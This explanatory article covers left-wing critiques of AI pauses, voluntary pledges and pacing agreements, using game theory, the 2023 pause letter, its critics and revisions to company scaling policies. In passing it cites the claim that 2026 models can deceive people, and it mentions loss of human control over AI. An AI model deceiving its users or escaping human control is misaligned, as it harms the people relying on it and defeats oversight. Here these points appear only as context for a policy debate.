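# Left critiques of voluntary agreements, pauses and other coordination remedies for AI races

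## What coordination remedies are and what the left objects to

A coordination remedy is an arrangement in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI), or their governments, accept a common limit to stop the developers from racing one another. Some remedies are pauses, which halt the training or release of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Others are forms of pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Either would mainly restrict the frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, and in September 2026 several chief executives proposed that the leading companies slow down together.

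Some of the sharpest criticism of coordination remedies comes from the left, although some on the left are campaigning for a compulsory halt. The critics object to who would make the agreements and who would profit from them, and some doubt the danger the agreements are meant to prevent. They are responding to a case for coordination that comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

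### Why companies race when they would rather not

In this example, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI fast or slowly. The invented numbers below show how much each company values an outcome, counting its profits, market position and the chance of a disaster that would hurt it too. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
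| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both go fast and get 2, though each would get 3 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term for the American companies in the summer of 2026. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

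*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, offers a reason why real companies might have payoffs in this order. It starts from a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that spends less on safety moves faster and improves its expected place, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once everyone has cut, the companies are roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage from being first, and Askell and her colleagues conceded that this advantage may not exist, since latecomers can often copy the leader's research.

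They also listed five things that make cooperation easier. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table. Cooperation is more likely when companies benefit a lot from slowing down together (the 3 is high), when a company that slows alone does not lose much (the 1 is not too low), when a company gains little by cheating (the 4 is not much above the 3) and when a full race is bad for everyone (the 2 is low).

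Whether mutual caution is better than mutual recklessness depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each, so there is no dilemma within a single round. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two reckless players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. On those numbers, mutual caution becomes the better outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent.

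In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own. In a middle range, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. Some firms might therefore slow down out of self-interest, without government involvement.

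Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the firms' only gain from slowing down together is a lower risk of disaster. The technology critic Cory Doctorow, in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), gave a different reason why companies might prefer 3 to 2. He argued that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so each company must keep paying for newer models just to hold its customers. Slowing down together would save all the companies money even if AI posed no danger. The same table fits both accounts, so an observer cannot tell which is true from a company's willingness to slow down alone.

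### The remedies, from weakest to strongest

The weakest remedy is a single company's voluntary commitment, a published promise that no law enforces. If A promises to go slow and keeps its promise, B's best reply is to go fast, and A gets 1. The promise may still help by showing rivals what a limit could look like, but under the payoffs in the table, A does better by dropping it.

Companies that agree to go slow are aiming for the cell where each gets 3. Each could still gain 1 by breaking the agreement, so it needs some penalty, and the simplest is the threat of a renewed race. Suppose the companies play the game repeatedly, and each goes slow until the other cheats, then goes fast for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. It gains nothing overall if it values the next round's payoff at least half as much as this round's. If cheating can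 stay hidden for four rounds, that threshold rises to about 84 percent. Fudenberg and Koh found the same weakness in their fuller model, where pacing is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its internal progress. Outside evaluators who track internal research would help.

A national law can change the payoffs directly by penalizing companies that go fast. If the penalty were more than 1, going slow would be the better choice whatever the other company did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that people in the industry wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. This approach is binding coordination, in which a state or a treaty imposes and enforces a common limit. A national law, however, does not stop companies abroad from going fast.

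A treaty would close the gap, but it would recreate the game with two governments in place of A and B. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described a plan for a deal between all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) No world government exists to enforce such a deal, so the signatories must do the inspecting and punishing themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) modelled two states that each choose to race or pause, and allowed the harm from losing control of the technology to exceed the benefit of winning. Under that condition, a moratorium can serve each state's own interest, so the signatories may have reason to enforce one.

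Profit sharing is meant to make winning less tempting, without limiting speed. Its best-known form is the windfall clause, a firm's promise to give away a set share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The effect on the race depends on the terms. If each company gives away half of everything, all the numbers in the table halve and fast remains the better choice. If a company gives away half of whatever it earns above 3, a lone racer keeps 3.5, which is still more than 3. But if a lone racer must give its slower rival more than 1, slow becomes the better choice for both. A clause that sends the money to charity or the public may be good for other reasons but still leave the race unchanged.

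### Three objections

The table includes only the two companies, and most of the left's case starts with the people it leaves out. Shops in a price war face the same dilemma. Each cuts its prices and all of them would prefer a truce, but customers are better off without one. Askell and colleagues used this example and contrasted it with pollution, where unrestrained competition hurts both producers and the public. They thought a race to the bottom on safety was more like pollution. They also insisted that companies could agree on a level of safety spending and still compete in research, a much narrower agreement than a joint pause.

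The cartel charge is that rivals who agree to slow down are restricting competition for their own gain. The suspicion has a firm legal basis. An article in Lawfare explained that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, and that American courts ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal without weighing the reasons for them. If the charge is right, companies would seek an antitrust exemption (permission to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid) more eagerly than outside inspection, propose terms that restrain rivals more than safety requires, and call for a slowdown when competition is costing them most. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown could be how fast they were spending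 money.

The charge that coordination entrenches the leading firms applies to safety rules as well as agreements. A test that costs ten million dollars is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but may put a new one out of business, so safety rules can protect the leading firms from challengers even if nobody intended it. If the charge is right, we would expect the leaders to lobby for the rules, small firms and open-source developers to fight them, and the leaders' market share to grow after the rules take effect. Rules that exempt small developers, or that the leaders oppose, would count against the charge.

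According to the profit-motive objection, a remedy fails if it leaves firms with the same financial reason to race. Lovely argues in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would not readily switch it off. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed profit motives among the obstacles to a slowdown in September 2026 and noted that Anthropic was heading for a record share offering. If the objection holds, companies will keep their promises while doing so barely reduces their profits, and weaken or reinterpret them once a rival threatens to pull ahead. Strong evidence against the objection would be a company that kept a promise for years at the expense of its profits while its rivals did not.

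The three objections can favor different remedies. A strict law with real penalties answers the profit-motive objection fairly well but may worsen entrenchment.

### The strands of the left

In the autumn of 2026, New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust official Lina Khan and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy appeared at the People's AI Assembly. Klein told Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that resistance to AI was really resistance to the power of oligarchs. The various strands of the left critique share this view, but they hold it for different reasons.

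AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and many of them think talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that governments' interest in existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) ended up tying them more closely to technology companies, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry.

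Antimonopoly critics, including Doctorow, Hanley and Rao, see concentrated corporate power as the main danger and competition law as a main remedy. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Antimonopoly critics also see a role for regulation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concluded that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards.

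Democratic socialists want elected governments and organised workers to control AI. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), asked how labour power and state regulation could form a "pincer movement" against the dangers. Marxists doubt that regulation can do so much while the companies stay in private hands, because they think competition forces owners to expand whether or not they want to. Smith (2026), in *In The Crosshairs Of AI*, traced the spread of AI to a "mad rush for profit and power". Decolonial and Global South critics ask which countries would write the rules. A limit agreed in Washington and Beijing might preserve the lead of the countries already ahead, while the countries that supply the industry's minerals and much of its low-paid data work get no vote.

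These groups disagree most about competition. Antimonopoly critics see it as the solution and object that a pact between the largest firms would remove it. Marxists argue that competition drives the race, so breaking two companies into six would only add more competitors.

Left critics also disagree about whether the danger is real. Doctorow dismissed alarm about superintelligence as criti-hype, meaning criticism that advertises a technology by repeating its makers' claims about its power. Phillips answered that hype and danger can coexist. The digital rights group Fight for the Future argued similarly in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), and asked for strict rules that would neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies.

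People on the left also disagree about tactics, even where nobody is proposing a deal with the companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quoted two left-wing writers on a moratorium on new data centres. Holly Buck thought a moratorium would merely move AI development elsewhere and change who could use the results. Aaron Regunberg called it the only leverage available for forcing democratic control.

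### Critics on the right, and the safety advocates

Two of the three objections are also common on the right. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, drew on the economist George Stigler to argue that large firms welcome regulation because they can absorb the cost and newcomers cannot. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of pursuing "regulatory capture". The term properly means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, made the cartel charge in nearly the same words as the antimonopoly left.

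Coulter credited Silicon Valley's inventions to the absence of regulation and wanted it to remain unregulated, whereas the left critics mostly want the state to do more. Investors may also have a financial interest, since those who back new companies would bear part of the cost of rules that favour old ones. None of this makes the charges false, but agreement between left and right about a cartel is weak evidence that they would support the same alternative.

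The proposals that left critics object to come largely from safety advocates, people and groups concerned mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. These advocates are also divided over how to respond to the danger. Lovely observed that many of the first people to take the risk of extinction seriously went into theoretical research or founded AI companies, while others tried to get people to stop building the technology.

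Those who work with companies tend to favour evaluations, shared standards and disclosure, with stricter rules to follow as evidence accumulates. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' petition but would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. Those who want a compulsory halt think there is no time for this. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, which argued for faster rules and not for a halt, noted that nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and California's passage of SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025. It compared this with the forecast by Amodei, who favours transparency first, that powerful AI would arrive within one or two years.

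## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer of advanced AI to stop training larger models for six months. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the institute. Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal organisations calling for AI regulation. Within days, four AI ethics researchers published a reply that included an early version of the profit-motive objection.

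### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on "all AI labs" to voluntarily pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a binding moratorium.

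The proposed pause was narrower than the letter's title suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", and that other AI research and products already on the market could continue. The letter had not defined "more powerful", but the FAQs suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers accepted as a rough guide to a model's power.

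During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the labs against them. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems meeting them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks that identify synthetic media, and make companies liable for harm caused by AI. The institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months.

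The letter's reasoning closely followed the prisoner's dilemma. The institute believed that the leading labs wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The letter also quoted OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit their growth in computing power, and added: "That point is now." But it did not name an inspector or specify a penalty for a lab that continued.

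More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A few early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify signatures.

### The reply from four AI ethics researchers

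The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation and replied through the DAIR Institute, a research organisation Gebru founded after Google dismissed her.

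In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" make people imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so trust the output too readily and hold the software responsible for what its builders did.

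The four researchers listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, and said that the letter addressed none of these harms. That was an overstatement. The letter did ignore the workers who filter the models' outputs and the artists whose work the companies used. But it asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", a problem that watermarks are meant to address. It also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and her colleagues quoted with approval.

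They traced these gaps to longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly committed to a future in which enhanced humans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The institute replied to such critics that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

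The letter had described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". Gebru and colleagues' last argument was that this race was a series of decisions "driven by the profit motive", and that regulation should shape those decisions. They rejected the idea that the race was inevitable and that people could choose only "how fast to run".

They wanted regulation that began with transparency. Companies would have to make clear when media is synthetic, and to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Companies would also be accountable for their products' outputs. The people most affected, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists and gig workers, would have a say.

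### Objections to the sponsor and objections to the pause

Much of this criticism concerned the letter's backers, including their funding. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute, and PC Gamer put the foundation's 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million, the largest on the institute's list. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that anyone thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

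*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a commentary from the same month, spelled out the commercial suspicion that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI while companies with ties to the signatories caught up. The letter's terms do allow this, since a company below the threshold could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level. But such a pause would have narrowed the leader's advantage, which is close to the reverse of the entrenchment charge. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

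The institute's funding and philosophy are reasons to read its terms carefully, but they do not settle whether a pause would work. On that question the four researchers offered essentially one argument, in the sentence about how fast to run. A pause changes the speed of development but leaves the companies' owners and investors in place, so when it ends, each company has the same financial reason to race as before. This is a good argument against a pause on its own. But the letter paired the pause with liability and audits, which would make recklessness less profitable, and Gebru and her colleagues also wanted builders held accountable for their products.

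Companies in a prisoner's dilemma also decide freely, so the point about decisions does not refute the letter's picture of labs locked in a race. If profit drives those decisions, an appeal to each company's conscience will probably fail, and a rule has to bind all of them.

The researchers' own demands need such a rule too. If a single company published its training data and architecture, rivals could copy its methods and artists could search the data for their work and sue, while its competitors would face neither risk. A voluntary promise to disclose would therefore be about as fragile as a voluntary promise to pause. Six months after the letter, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no major technology company had committed to transparency about its training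 data. Gebru and her colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a law from the start. The letter also called for new regulators and liability rules alongside the pause, but it left the pause itself to the companies unless they failed to act quickly.

Their rules would also be easier to enforce across borders. A government can demand disclosure from any company that sells in its market, wherever that company trains its models. A pause has to apply wherever training happens, because a model that escaped human control in one country could do damage in all of them. The four researchers considered that danger imaginary, so they had no reason to work out how to stop training in other countries. Someone who takes the danger seriously cannot simply adopt their rules instead of a pause.

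Gebru did want the industry to slow down. UMBC's *Timnit Gebru Says Artificial Intelligence Needs to Slow Down* (2021) quoted her complaint to Wired that "the incentive structure is not such that you slow down". In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, a Communications of the ACM interview from when the EU's AI Act was still pending, she said that reactive laws "don't slow anyone down". She defended requiring technology companies to prove their products harmless, as she thought makers of food, cars and medicine already must, and concluded that "you have to slow them down and invest in alternative futures". Such a rule has no end date and could hold a company back for much longer than six months.

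The statement's other practical claim was that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

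That is fairly good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) pointed out that the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect research funding, institutional agendas or what regulators attend to. The AI Now Institute was complaining about institutions of this kind when it said that interest in existential risk had drawn governments closer to the companies.

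### Why people signed

Gebru and her colleagues were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the signatories why they had done so and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and interviewed 21 signatories.

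Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the letter to influence the public. Others hoped to alert regulators or give cautious companies an excuse to hold back.

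Many of the signatories' worries would have fitted into the DAIR statement, including misinformation, job losses and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators abroad did traumatic work for low pay and without psychological support. No signatory in the study would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed widely about what should replace it. Vardi and MIT's Phillip Isola raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, while the technology executive Alessandro Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

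The sample was tiny, it leaned towards MIT, and people chose whether to answer, so these proportions may not hold for the other signatories. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the paper for a course, acknowledged the bias, but they reached many of the early experts whose names had given the letter its authority. The institute's staff had written the text after consulting a few specialists, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. This gives some support to the complaint that a longtermist sponsor had set the terms of the discussion. The paper also shows that people could support the letter for much the same reasons that led Gebru and her colleagues to reject it.

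Some signatories explained the race in terms closer to game theory than to the DAIR statement. Isola blamed competition, citing "not just money but market and evolutionary forces". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop.

### After the six months

No company paused. In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He had an obvious reason to say this after the letter's main request had failed. But the signatories in the MIT study said much the same in April and May, before the six months were up, which makes his account more believable.

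Tegmark attributed the companies' behaviour largely to money, telling Albergotti that everybody was driving towards a cliff "because there's a lot of money right off the edge". He now wanted "an FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency to which companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. Gebru had made the same comparison with medicine. She and Tegmark still described the danger very differently, but both wanted companies to bear the burden of proof.

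The institute had moved further in this direction by the letter's first anniversary. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that they were "placing profit above people". He concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". He also listed government actions from that year, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the first international summit on AI safety and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The EU had been working on its law since well before March 2023.

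The episode provides little evidence about whether a verified joint pause could last, because nobody set one up. It is evidence against relying on a public appeal, and it casts some doubt on the institute's belief that the labs secretly wanted to stop. A company that preferred a joint pause to a race could have offered to stop if its rivals did, and it would have lost little by making the offer. In September 2023, Aguirre said the companies had acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" one might happen.

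Three years later, the head of one of those companies argued that the letter had come too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a coordinated slowdown but thought that a pause "made little sense back then", because developers could not have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so trying to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were rich enough to learn from.

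Amodei's company would have been subject to the pause, so he is not a neutral judge, but the argument is reasonable about technical research. It does not cover the letter's other purpose for the pause, which was to give regulators, auditors and liability law time to catch up. Nobody needed a more capable model to begin that work. Amodei wrote in 2026 that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023, although the institute admitted that six months would not have been enough.

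## Company promises to stop if AI becomes too dangerous

The 2023 letter asked developers to stop at once, whatever their models could do. That September, just as the six-month pause it requested would have ended, Anthropic promised to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months, and Meta had one by 2025. Such a promise avoids Amodei's complaint that the letter came too early, because a company need not stop until it has a dangerous model to study. But the promise is still voluntary, and the company can rewrite it.

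### How a conditional pledge works

The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and chooses a test for it. It then decides what safeguards a model with that capability needs, and promises to pause if those safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this scheme to hacking, among other dangers. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI uses automated tests to look for this ability and can follow up with slower studies by human experts. If a model reaches this level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then protect the model during development as well as after release.

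OpenAI judges each of these steps itself. A committee of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. Both companies sometimes invite outside experts to test or comment, but neither gives them a veto.

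The tests have proved less decisive than Anthropic hoped, according to its review of its first two and a half years under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk of their helping to make a weapon was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could cite the same uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

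### The pledges of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it. None of the commitments was a promise to stop. The companies said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

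In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on safety. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, a larger group of companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

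The companies' pause clauses differed in wording. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as PC Gamer quoted it, required a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Meta promised in 2025 that "we will stop development" of a model that reaches a critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated". Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted Meta's words in an August letter calling on Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to honour their pledges and pause.

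OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safety requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it might never have to apply the halt clause as written.

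### How companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company scored 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent.

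These scores measure what companies disclosed, and some companies may have done more than they published, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores could also be too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points only because they made no audio or images. Meta received a point for protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

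The results partly fit the profit-motive objection, under which companies would be expected to keep the promises that cost them least. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but this is inconsistent with the companies' individual scores.) However, some of the eleven largely do not develop models, and a company that does has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret.

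In an earlier review summarised by Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in their first year, and six replied. The magazine found more evidence of technical measures, such as testing models by attacking them, than of information sharing or public reporting. Neither study could show whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments. The scores also could not show whether companies would keep a promise to stop, because the White House had not asked for one.

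### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's policy is a better test because the company has published every revision since 2023, and the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the changes. In October 2024 the company retained its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. But it replaced tests fixed in advance with a more general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it lengthened the gap between full assessments from three months to six. It said that good tests changed too often to fix in advance, and that frequent assessments left less time for thorough ones.

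In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level. In May 2025 it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model for the first time, and in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people. These reasons are plausible, but the company made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

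The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had ever required it to pause.

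Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

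In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic promises to go slow if its rivals do, or if it is so far ahead that it would keep the lead anyway. It makes no promise for the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous and a company has the strongest reason to keep going. The promise to match rivals' caution is still worth something, because it gives them reason to expect that Anthropic would go slow if they did. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has strong evidence about its rivals.

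Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance as before. Anthropic said the most sensitive details needed tighter control as the company grew.

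Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments, but many outsiders had understood the pause as binding. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

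### Whether pledges delay law or prepare the way for it

Anthropic's revision comes close to confirming the left's first argument, that firms under pressure from investors rewrite promises once they begin to cost money. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But competition would also push a company that cared only about safety to weaken its promise if it believed that a less careful rival would take its place. Anthropic's conduct cannot show how much each motive mattered. The choice between remedies may not depend on the answer, because in either case one company's promise to stop on its own is unlikely to survive a close race.

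The left's second argument is that pledges delay legislation by making it seem less urgent. The AI Now Institute's complaint about voluntary, industry-led work is consistent with this argument, and Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, made a similar criticism in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He said technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting one of the checks that its own framework lacks. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards governments had yet to require,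 including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

Lobbying of this kind shows that a company can make promises while opposing laws, but not that the promises delayed the laws. Congress might have been just as slow without them, and Anthropic itself complained in February 2026 that discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

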